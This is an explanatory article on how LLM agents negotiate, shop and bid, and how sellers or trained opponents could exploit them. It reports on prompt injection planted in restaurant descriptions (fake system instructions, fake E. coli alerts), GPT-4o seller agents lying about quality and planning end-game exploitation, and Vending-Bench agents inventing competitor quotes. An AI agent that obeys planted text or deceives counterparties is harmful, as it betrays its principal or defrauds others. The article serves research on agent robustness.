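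Surplus lost to delay also does not go to the counterparty, so an opponent profits from stalling only if it loses less by waiting than the agent does. In the experiment, where each agent knew both discount factors, buyers got 71% of the surplus when the seller lost a lot from delay and 40% when the buyer did. Their equilibrium shares were about 91% and 13%. The patient side could therefore have taken much more, and an optimizing opponent might do so if it discovered that an agent was in a hurry.

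There is some evidence that bargainers who hold out get a larger share of the surplus. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it kept 65% of the surplus, and the negotiations lasted 2.46 rounds. When GPT-5-mini sold to GPT-5.2, it kept 48%, and the negotiations lasted 2.03 rounds. Liang and Xu attribute the difference to GPT-5.2's greater willingness to wait, but both the buyer and the seller changed between the two cases, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of patience from that of other skills.

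Instructing an agent to be more patient does not always help. For a principal who loses 10% per round, all nine models did best on average as sellers when their instructions stated that true cost. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the instructions overstated the cost of delay. The researchers picked the best setting from the same negotiations they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably smaller than it looks.

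### Why do agents bargain this way?

**Training for helpfulness** may be one cause. Companies train models to cooperate with whoever is writing to them, which in a negotiation includes the counterparty. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models gave in to persistent people and conceded where a human would have held out. The soft offers of well-informed agents also fit this explanation. But the models were not always accommodating. The buyers in the car experiment resisted what they thought the seller wanted, and the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* regularly misled each other.

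Liang and Xu reject a general explanation of this kind because models from different companies differed in whom they favored. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, buyers got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These results rule out a shared tendency to favor buyers, but the models could still share a tendency to concede, because two equally accommodating agents could split the surplus in any proportion.

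**Imitation of human text** could explain anchoring and round-number prices, which are common among people, but the models do not simply copy how people bargain. In the house sale, people split the surplus evenly and the small OpenAI models did not. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with several frontier models in the same games and found that the two groups earned similar amounts with different strategies. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports departures from typical human patterns. Models might still have learned from how people write about bargaining, such as dialogue for an obliging salesperson, which can differ from what people do with money at stake.

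Cosentino and colleagues favor **weak planning over several turns** as the explanation. Their agents understood the other side and could describe a sensible single trade, but did not coordinate it with later ones. The researchers tried to help by requiring each agent to state what it would give up and what it wanted in return before every offer. With both sides informed, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the completed deals were no more efficient.

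Poor planning cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the improvement from profit training required very little planning. The Qwen3-30B buyer described in the previous section learned within 12 rounds of training to open far below its budget. The model was evidently able to make low offers before this training but did not do so by default. This suggests that it acquired its bargaining habits in earlier training, though it does not show whether they came from human text or from training for helpfulness.

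Experiments could separate the three explanations if the counterparty stays the same. Having copies of one model bargain with each other is unsuitable because any change affects both sides. Liang and Xu found that giving GPT-5.2 more time to reason did not change how the surplus was divided, but both sides got the extra time. A scripted counterparty like the one in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) avoids this problem.

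To test the effect of helpfulness training, researchers could train several versions of one base model to be more or less accommodating and compare the prices they negotiate with the same counterpart. To test for imitation, they could keep the payoffs identical but remove the words "buyer" and "seller", replace dollars with an unfamiliar unit, and avoid familiar goods. If sellers then stopped giving way, their earlier concessions probably came from associations learned from text, since the planning problem would be unchanged.

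A program could help the agent plan by showing it how much each possible offer is likely to earn over the rest of the negotiation, while leaving the choice to the agent. An agent held back only by poor planning should then pick the most profitable offer, so one that still concedes after seeing that holding out would earn more has a problem other than planning.

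## Buying agents and sellers who optimize against them

A shopping agent often collects several offers and picks one without bargaining, so a seller may gain more from knowing how the agent picks than from knowing the most it would pay. If the agent favors the fastest reply or the listing at the top of the page, a seller can invest in speed or placement and charge more than a rival with the same product. Neither tactic breaks a shop's usual rules, and wording a description to suit the agent is usually legitimate too, as long as it is true.

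### A market of simulated restaurants

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) is the most detailed experiment on such markets. It simulated a market in which every customer and every business had its own language model agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were Mexican restaurants in one set of tests and building contractors in another. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with their agents, received priced proposals and paid for one.

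Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's gain from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

Here V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the business provides everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If a plate costs $11 on average, V is $22. A customer who pays $10 then comes out $12 ahead if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $10 if it lacks the live music they asked for. The agents knew the average price and were instructed to meet every requirement as cheaply as possible.

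The buying agent used one of two kinds of search. In "perfect search", it received the three businesses that best matched the request. In "lexical search", it wrote its own query and got pages of ten results based on menu items. With perfect search, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain in the market. Lexical search lowered the total, but the leading commercial models still did better than the simple strategy of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignoring amenities.

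Giving the agents more options made their purchases worse. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o, the least affected model. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better at its normal settings. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every business it saw, but this did not lead to better purchases.

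Bansal and colleagues suspect that an agent with a long list starts more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receives poor proposals early and accepts one of them.

### Answering first

First-proposal bias is a buying agent's tendency to accept the first offer it receives without comparing it with others. It differs from anchoring because the agent stops before it sees another offer.

Every model in the study had this bias, choosing the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. GPT-4.1 was the least biased when it hired contractors, but it still chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although in this case it was only 4.5-fold.

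These figures do not show how much money the bias costs. In a related test of search order, the three competing businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of reply order, taking the first proposal cost the customer nothing. The loss depends on how much a fast seller charges. In the example above, suppose a slow restaurant would have charged $10 and a fast one asks $18. An agent that takes the first acceptable offer then gains $4 instead of $12. The agents in the test knew the average price, however, and might have refused an offer so far above it. A test in which the fastest seller was also the most expensive would measure the loss.

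The sellers were ordinary language models that did not optimize against the buyers or learn from earlier sales, so they had no chance to discover that replying quickly helped them sell. Exploiting the bias would take little optimization, though, since a short script can immediately answer every inquiry with a high price.

### Fake awards and planted commands

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a business could win customers with a manipulative description. They compared an honest description with five others:

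- **False authority:** invented awards and certificates, such as a mention in the Michelin Guide.
- **Social proof:** made-up reviews and a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers.
- **Fear of competitors:** warnings about food poisoning at nearby restaurants.
- **Basic prompt injection:** text posing as a system instruction to always choose this restaurant.
- **Strong prompt injection:** a fake emergency alert that accused named rivals of an E. coli outbreak or credit card fraud and forbade the agent to contact them.

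The researchers counted how many of three payments went to the manipulative business. The descriptions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually averaged fewer than one such payment, though Gemini averaged 1.6 under strong injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment. False authority and social proof also worked on the two small models. Qwen3-14B paid the manipulators little, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone.

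Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted virtually every manipulation, but in some conditions it took the first offer every time. In those conditions, a restaurant whose fake award or planted command had failed could still have made the sale by replying sooner.

Nobody revised the descriptions after seeing which ones failed. An attacker who did might have more success, even against Claude. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results need to be replicated on newer ones.

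### Position on the page

Agents that choose directly from a shop's results page can favor products in certain positions. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on nearly 4,000 choices each and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

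They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which the probability of choosing product j is

p(j) = exp(U(j)) / sum of exp(U(k)) over all eight products

U(j) adds up the effects of the product's attributes, including its position and the logarithm of its price. If all eight products were identical, an unbiased agent would choose each position 12.5% of the time. The fitted effects imply a much wider spread:

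| Agent | Least favored position | Most favored position |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bottom row, first column: 3% | Top row, second column: 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | Bottom row, third column: 4% | Top row, first column: 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Bottom row, second column: 6% | Top row, third column: 20% |

The same estimates imply how much more a seller could charge in a better position. With Claude, a move from the bottom row to the top adds 1.224 to U, and a rise of 1 in the log of the price subtracts 1.623. The seller could therefore multiply its price by exp(1.224 / 1.623), or about 2.1, and still sell as often as before. The multiple is about 1.9 with GPT-4.1 and 1.17 with Gemini. The larger multiples are rough because the researchers kept the price changes modest.

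Badges also had large effects. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, the shop's "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to between 7.9% and 8.9%. An advertiser who buys a place in the top row has to accept that label. According to the fitted effects, the benefit of the top row clearly outweighs the label's penalty with Claude and GPT-4.1, but with Gemini the label cancels about three quarters of the benefit.

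Agents also overlooked small savings. When one product was 1% cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4o chose a more expensive one in over 25% of trials and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 in over 63%. GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper product about 9% of the time. A seller facing such agents can charge a little more than its rivals and lose few sales.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Also telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price, but some of the bias remained. The bias also persisted when the agents received a ranked text list without images, the format in which a shop might send its catalog directly to an agent.

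In the restaurant market, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose almost evenly among three identical businesses, regardless of their position in the search results. Only the small Qwen3-4B had a strong preference, choosing the third business in 57% to 67% of cases. These agents could question the businesses before paying, so the order of replies may have replaced list order as the deciding factor.

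A seller who tunes its listings to one model may have to start again when the developer updates it. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored listings in the bottom row, while the official release favored those in the top row.

### Descriptions rewritten for agents

A seller that can't control its product's position can still change the product's description. Allouah and colleagues first recorded 200 choices by a buying agent in each of eight product categories. They then gave a second model, such as GPT-4.1, one product's details and the sales shares of all eight products, and asked it to write a description that would appeal more to the buying agent. They told it not to invent features or add irrelevant keywords. Finally, they repeated the 200 choices with the new description and the same positions.

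The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most of the rewrites had no clear effect, but in six of the 24 combinations of buyer and category, the share rose by 9 to 23.6 points. One mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, and a phone cover gained 23.6 with Gemini.

The seller's model had data on how this buyer behaved, which made it partly an optimizing opponent. But it wrote only one version and could not test it before the final measurement. A real seller could try hundreds of versions and keep the best one.

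A seller can gain market share without the buyer losing anything. The products kept their prices and features, and the agent may have switched to one that suited the buyer just as well. Showing exploitation would require evidence that a rewritten listing led the agent to buy something worse or more expensive than it otherwise would have.

### Lying about quality

The buyer's loss is easier to measure when the seller lies. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built TruthMarketTwin, a simulated market of ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers chose whether to produce high or low quality and which to advertise. The platform set the price based on the advertised quality, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying.

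In some runs, ratings were the only discipline. In others, a seller could also attach a "warrant", a deposit that went to the buyer if the claim proved false. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8, and challenging a claim cost the buyer $1. Each sale then had one of these results:

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high | $4 | $4 |
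| Sells low quality as low | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high | $6 | −$4 |
| Sells low quality as high with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a false warrant with probability p, the seller's average profit from it is 6 − 8p dollars. That is less than the $4 the seller would make by selling high quality honestly if p is more than one quarter.

With ratings alone, about 13% of sales were fraudulent (an average of 45.8 out of 357 per run). Warrants reduced this to about 3% (14 out of 462). Buyers' total gain nearly doubled, from $776 to $1,485, and sellers' profits also rose, from $1,234 to $1,625, because they produced more high-quality goods.

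The experiment was a poor test of ratings, because the buyers had far more money than they needed to buy all the sellers' goods, and every listed product sold. A bad rating therefore never cost a seller any money, and the most profitable strategy was to lie about every item. The GPT-4o sellers lied much less, so they were not maximizing profit, and sellers trained to do so could have done far more damage.

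The same flaw affects the result for warrants, which were optional. Since the buyers bought everything, a seller interested only in profit would have lied without attaching one. The drop in fraud shows how GPT-4o reacts to the option of a warrant, but not that warrants would stop a determined cheat. They could do that only if buyers refused claims of high quality made without a warrant.

Lei and colleagues also put the sellers under financial pressure. With warrants, fraudulent sales fell to zero when the platform raised its fees and to an average of one per run when sellers were in debt. During a price war, they averaged 8.0 with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. Even without warrants, fraud was much lower than in the earlier tests, possibly because the sellers could now message one another.

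The sellers answered questions about their plans before they acted. In the runs with only ratings, all of them planned to exploit the end of the game, when a reputation is no longer worth protecting. About 63% showed interest in escaping a bad record by returning under a new identity. The sellers may have got some of these ideas from the questions, so their answers are weaker evidence than their actual sales.

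*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yu, 2026) reports that telling a seller's agent to be honest does not reliably make it honest. Yu proposes a reputation penalty based on complaints, for platforms that cannot check the products themselves. The penalty ignores the low level of complaints that even honest sellers receive, and it grows with the seller's reputation because trusted sellers' claims get less scrutiny. Yu reports that buyers did substantially better under this penalty than when a lying seller faced none.

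### Suppliers who try to overcharge

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs. An agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers are hostile. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* lists unreasonable prices and bait-and-switch offers among their tactics. Other suppliers deliver late or not at all. The score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs.

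The hostile suppliers are a standard part of the benchmark. Andon Labs does not tune them to the model under test, so they are adversarial but do not optimize against it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, reports a sharp decline from the previous version:

| Model | Final balance, maximum effort | Final balance, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
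| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Some of the decline from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 came from dealings with suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 spent more than $9,000 on a "membership". Opus 4.7 also negotiated prices down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted.

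Anthropic attributes the difference to training. Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, but the company found that this training also contributed to dishonest behavior. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which behaved more honestly in the simulation but was more susceptible to scammers and worse at negotiating.

Judging by the balances alone would overstate the effect of that decision, because Opus 4.8 had other problems. It often left the machine mostly empty and spent effort rewriting its strategy notes. At maximum effort, it also used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that these tokens filled its working memory, so it had to condense its records more often and forgot more. That would explain why it did better at the lower setting. The payments to fraudulent suppliers and the negotiated prices are more direct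 evidence of weakness against hostile counterparties, although forgetfulness may have contributed to them.

Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort setting. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (August 2026) reports a record average balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, only slightly above Opus 4.7's best result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the record. Poor stocking and pricing may account for much of this shortfall, and the final balance does not show how much of it went to suppliers.

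Some agents deceived the suppliers in turn. Fable 5 and Opus 5 both invented lower quotes from competitors to get better prices. Opus 5 set the record but Fable 5 did comparatively badly, so this tactic does not guarantee a good result.

In another version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing vending machines and can trade with and write to one another. Their rivals are other leading models that nobody has tuned against them. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, and Fable 5 later finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol then beat Opus 5, even though it paid its customers $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid only $8.54 across six runs.

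## Repeated auctions and games against trained opponents

The hostile suppliers in Vending-Bench 2 use the same tactics on every model. A seller that repeatedly auctions the same kind of item to the same agent can tailor its tactics to that agent, because every bid reveals something about the bidder. A bidding rule that is safe in a single auction can therefore lose a lot of money over a thousand auctions.

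### Truthful bidding in one auction and in many

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, or the seller's minimum (the reserve price) if that is higher. A bidder who values the item at $10 can do no better than bid $10. Bidding $8 would not lower the price, which depends on the other bids, but it would lose the item to a rival who bids $9. Bidding $12 changes the result only when the price would fall between $10 and $12, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to them.

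Since the rule requires no knowledge of the rivals, it should suit a language model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with two older open-weight models from Meta. Three agents bid for an item that each valued differently, for example at 40, 65 and 90. The agent with the highest value won all 30 auctions with each model. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent bid its exact value of 90 every time. With Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

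The 29 inexact bids probably cost Llama 3.1 8B little. If the second-highest bid was close to 65, every bid from 75 to 100 won at about the same price. A bid of 75 is a mistake only if a rival bids between 75 and 90, and a bid of 100 only if a rival bids between 90 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that an auction's guarantee does not automatically hold for the agents bidding in it, and that checking who won would have missed the difference between the two models.

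The guarantee also assumes that a bid has no effect on later prices. Suppose a lone bidder always bids its true value of $10 and the reserve price is $5. It gains $5 in each auction. If the seller uses past bids to set the reserve at $9.90, the same bidder gains 10 cents. Over a thousand auctions at that reserve, it gains $100 instead of $5,000. Llama 4 Scout's perfect record would hurt it against such a seller, which could learn the agent's value from a single bid.

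Lone bidders who face a learning seller may be common in search advertising. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points out that a startup may be the only company bidding on its own name and still face a reserve price that depends on its past bids. Search engines rarely publish how they set reserves, so the evidence for this is anecdotal.

### Luring a bidder that learns from past results

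Bidding software often learns from experience instead of working out what the seller is doing. Researchers judge such software by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the best single option throughout:

Regret = max over i of Σ r(i, t) − Σ r(a(t), t)

Here r(i, t) is what option i would have earned in round t, a(t) is the option the software chose, and the sums run over all rounds. A "no-regret" algorithm has an average regret that shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. Many common no-regret algorithms are also "mean-based", meaning they almost never choose an option whose total earnings so far are clearly below those of the best option.

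Braverman and colleagues proved that a seller can take almost all of an item's value from a mean-based buyer. In a dollar version of their example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random over 1,200 rounds. It is worth $25 in half of the rounds, $50 in a quarter and $100 in a quarter. A seller who charges a fixed price can earn at most $30,000, for instance by charging $25 every time.

The seller instead offers only two options. A bid of zero gets nothing, and a bid of $100 gets the item. For the first 600 rounds, the seller charges the high bidder nothing. From round 601 on, the price is $100. The buyer keeps a separate record for each of its three values:

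| Item's value to the buyer | Last round in which it buys | Total gain over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | about 800 | $0 |
| $50 | 1,200 | $0 |
| $100 | 1,200 | $15,000 |

When the item is worth $50, the buyer loses $50 on every purchase in the second half. It keeps buying because the high bid gained enough in the free rounds that its running total stays positive until the last round, when it reaches zero. The seller earns $20,000 between rounds 601 and 800 and another $20,000 after that. The $40,000 total is a third more than it would earn at the best fixed price. The buyer keeps $15,000, half of what it would have kept at a fixed price of $25.

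With more options and more careful timing, the seller can get nearly the full $60,000 the items are worth. It can fix the whole schedule in advance, without knowing how often the buyer has each value or reacting to the bids. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, extended this result to several buyers at once.

The scheme requires a buyer who is willing to bid more than the item is worth. If the buyer never overbids, the seller can still beat the fixed price by lowering the reserve over time. In the same example, the seller could accept only bids of $50 for the first 400 rounds and then also accept $25. When the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the buyer keeps bidding $50 to the end because the total for that bid is still higher, even though $25 would now win. The seller earns $35,000.

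Continuing to overpay is less foolish than it looks because, as Braverman and colleagues note, the buyer cannot know whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. They also constructed a safer algorithm, which in effect compares the buyer's results at each value with how it would have done by bidding as though the item were worth less. The $50 buyer in the example would then notice that the $25 buyer had stopped at round 800 and was better off as a result. Against this algorithm, the seller can do no better than set a fixed reserve price.

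### Which learners are safe

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) moves from auctions to repeated games in general. It compares what an opponent can earn with its Stackelberg value, the amount it could earn by announcing a strategy in advance and letting the other player best-respond. The opponent can get at least about that much against any no-regret learner, and sometimes much more against a mean-based one.

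In their example, slightly simplified here, the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. The first number in each cell is the opponent's payoff and the second is the learner's:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent that announces its strategy can earn at most 0. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Middle and the opponent loses 2. If it plays Bottom less often, no column gives it a positive average payoff.

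Suppose the opponent plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. The learner soon settles on Left, whose total reaches 5 by the switch. After that, Left loses 1 per round, so its total drops below zero within a few rounds. Middle would now earn 1 per round, but its total starts at −500 and does not get back to zero until the end. The learner therefore plays Right for almost the whole second half, and the opponent collects nearly 1,000.

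The learner has almost no regret in the ordinary sense, because no single column would have done better over all 1,000 rounds. But if it had played Middle every time it played Right, it would have gained about 495. Swap regret measures this kind of gain, which comes from replacing one option with another wherever the player used it. Deng and colleagues proved that, in the long run, an opponent can average no more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with low swap regret. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner that has only two options or plays a constant-sum game, in which the two payoffs always add up to the same amount. Most auctions meet neither condition, because bidders can choose among many bids and an unsold item benefits nobody.

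Low swap regret is also necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is some game in which an opponent can earn substantially more than its Stackelberg value.

This protection has several gaps that matter to a buying agent. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that it can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information, such as most auctions, require stronger conditions. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), the link between swap regret and safety has no direct equivalent when players have budgets, and nearly every agent that spends money for a principal has a budget.

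Even in zero-sum games, an opponent that knows the learner's update rule can exploit it to some extent. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies a common family of learners and shows how the opponent can force total regret to grow at least in proportion to the larger of 1/η and ηT, where T is the number of rounds and η is how strongly the learner reacts to new results. If η is about 1/√T, both terms are about √T, so regret per round still shrinks toward zero. An η far above or below that value makes the learner much easier to exploit.

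### Do language models learn like this?

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 and several models of its generation. In every round, the prompt listed each option's losses in all earlier rounds, and the model gave its probability of choosing each option next. On most loss sequences, the average regret shrank over time, and GPT-4 sometimes did better than standard no-regret algorithms. When the models explained their choices, they tended to mention the sum or average of past results, which mean-based learners use to make their choices.

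But GPT-4 also recognized patterns that a mean-based learner would miss. When the better option alternated from round to round, it predicted which would be better next and had low regret. In another test, the costs alternated for a while and then one option became permanently worse. GPT-4 did very well when given the full history, but when given only the running totals, its regret was much larger than that of the standard algorithms.

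This second test resembles the seller's lure, which also depends on a sudden change. It suggests that an agent's vulnerability to such a seller may depend on how it stores its records. An agent that condenses them into totals to save space could lose the evidence that the price has changed.

GPT-4 did badly against an opponent that reacted to it. After the model gave its probabilities for two options, Park and colleagues assigned a loss of 10 to the option it favored and 0 to the other. The only safe reply is an even split. If the model puts 60% on one option, it loses an average of 6 per round, while always choosing the better option would lose an average of at most 5 over the whole game. Regret, the difference between the two, therefore grows by at least 1 per round. Over 20 runs, they could not rule out that the regret of GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo kept growing in proportion to the number of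 rounds. The opponent followed a fixed rule, but it was the most damaging rule available against a player that favors either option.

GPT-4o does not seem to learn from repeated auctions. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) ran 15 rounds of first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, and 15 rounds of second-price auctions. In the first-price auctions, the average distance from the optimal bid was 0.2523 on the paper's scale in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. The second-price results did not change significantly either.

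A bidder that ignores its past results can't be lured by free rounds, but a seller can measure its bids and set the reserve just below them. No published experiment seems to have tested a language model bidder against a seller that learns. The 1,200-round auction above would be an inexpensive first test, since the round in which a model stops buying would show how closely it resembles a mean-based learner.

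Training may help. Park and colleagues trained small models to minimize regret directly, and these models kept their regret low on the sequences on which GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, which an agent must keep low to be protected against manipulation. Its proofs are for a one-layer model, which is far simpler than a commercial language model.

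### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Go provides the clearest case of a very strong program with a serious weakness that nobody had noticed. KataGo, an open-source program, plays the board game at a superhuman level, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reported that a specially trained opponent could beat it reliably.

The researchers trained the opponent against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as the opponent improved. It learned to steer the game toward a ring-shaped group of stones, a pattern that KataGo misjudges badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports a win rate of more than 97%. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports more than 77% when KataGo examined 2,048 positions per move. The attack could still succeed when KataGo examined up to ten million.

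The opponent beats KataGo, but amateurs who lose to KataGo beat the opponent easily. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring attack and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs, so the weakness was not limited to KataGo.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training, with another round in February 2024. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes retraining one of the opponents against the May 2024 version of KataGo. The opponent used a larger, oblong ring and won 56% of its games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. This win rate was lower than against the undefended program, so the training had made the attack harder but had not removed the weakness.

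Since then, researchers have also tried changing the program's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge* used the original ring attack to test a network intended to take in more of the board at once. A fair test of any such defense would also involve training a new opponent against it, because KataGo's defenses looked better before researchers trained new opponents against them. No published defense seems to have eliminated the problem.

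Go is zero-sum, so these win rates set a minimum for exploitability. If the two sides take each color equally often, equilibrium play wins half the games. The 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means that its exploitability was at least 47 percentage points. The 56% win rate against the defended version means that its exploitability was at least 6 points, and a better opponent might raise that minimum.

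KataGo earned its reputation against players who were trying to play good Go. Those results were almost no guide to how it would do against a player who had searched for its mistakes. A language model's success in tournaments against other models is no better a guide, since those opponents have not searched for its mistakes either. The Go results can't be used to estimate how large a language model's weaknesses are or how hard they are to find. Measuring that requires opponents built to exploit language models.

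### Choices that are too easy to predict

In some games, a player is safe only if the opponent can't guess its next move. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested this in November 2026 with six current models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open-weight models Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. In one version of the game, the payoffs were as follows, with the model's first:

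| | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Model plays Top | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
| Model plays Bottom | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

In equilibrium the model should choose Top half the time, even though the $80 prize makes Top look attractive. At any other frequency, the opponent can gain by always playing the same side. When the models reasoned before answering, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases in games with these proportions. Human subjects in an earlier experiment chose it 96% of the time.

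An opponent that knows this will always play Right. By the payoffs in the table, the opponent then earns nearly $20 per game instead of its equilibrium average of $15, while the model earns a little over $10 instead of its equilibrium average of $18.75.

The models often identified the equilibrium. Foster read a sample of 68 replies, and in all those from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, the model worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single choice. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would flip a coin in equilibrium but had to pick one option.

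The models could not randomize on their own, even when Foster told them which probabilities to use. When asked to pick one of two letters with unequal probabilities, the reasoning models almost always picked the likelier one. When they were shown their earlier choices, they instead matched the target proportions too closely. Gemma 4, told to pick a letter a third of the time, picked it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences of ten choices. Random choices would produce about 12 such sequences. An opponent who kept count could often predict the last few choices with certainty.

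Foster then let the models request random numbers. This nearly solved the problem of following given probabilities, but in the game some models often didn't request a number when it would have helped most. Gemini 3.8 Flash requested one in every decision when the largest prize was modest, but in only 38% of decisions when it was large. Gemma 4 did so in 7% of decisions in the games with larger prizes.

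To measure how much an opponent could gain from this, Foster split each model's recorded replies in half, using one half to compute the opponent's best choice for each version of the prompt and the other to score that choice. When the models had random numbers available, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Against Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which used the random numbers in most decisions, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

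This opponent did optimize against each model, but only hypothetically. The prompt described a single game against a stranger, no money changed hands, and the models had no chance to notice a losing streak and adjust. A real opponent would also need to know roughly how the agent's prompt was worded, because the order of the two choices in the prompt strongly affected the answers when the payoffs favored neither.

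The same failing should cost a language model money in poker, where a player has to bluff at the right frequency and without a visible pattern. Researchers use the same no-regret methods as bidding software to compute near-equilibrium strategies for large games like poker. A model's score against such a strategy would understate its exploitability, because the strategy does not adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes.

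### Statistical traders and trained opponents

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* had people and language models play the same games, and also tested a program that computes its trades. In each game, three players each started with ten chips of every color. Green chips were worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player privately drew a value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other color. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades and kept whatever they gained.

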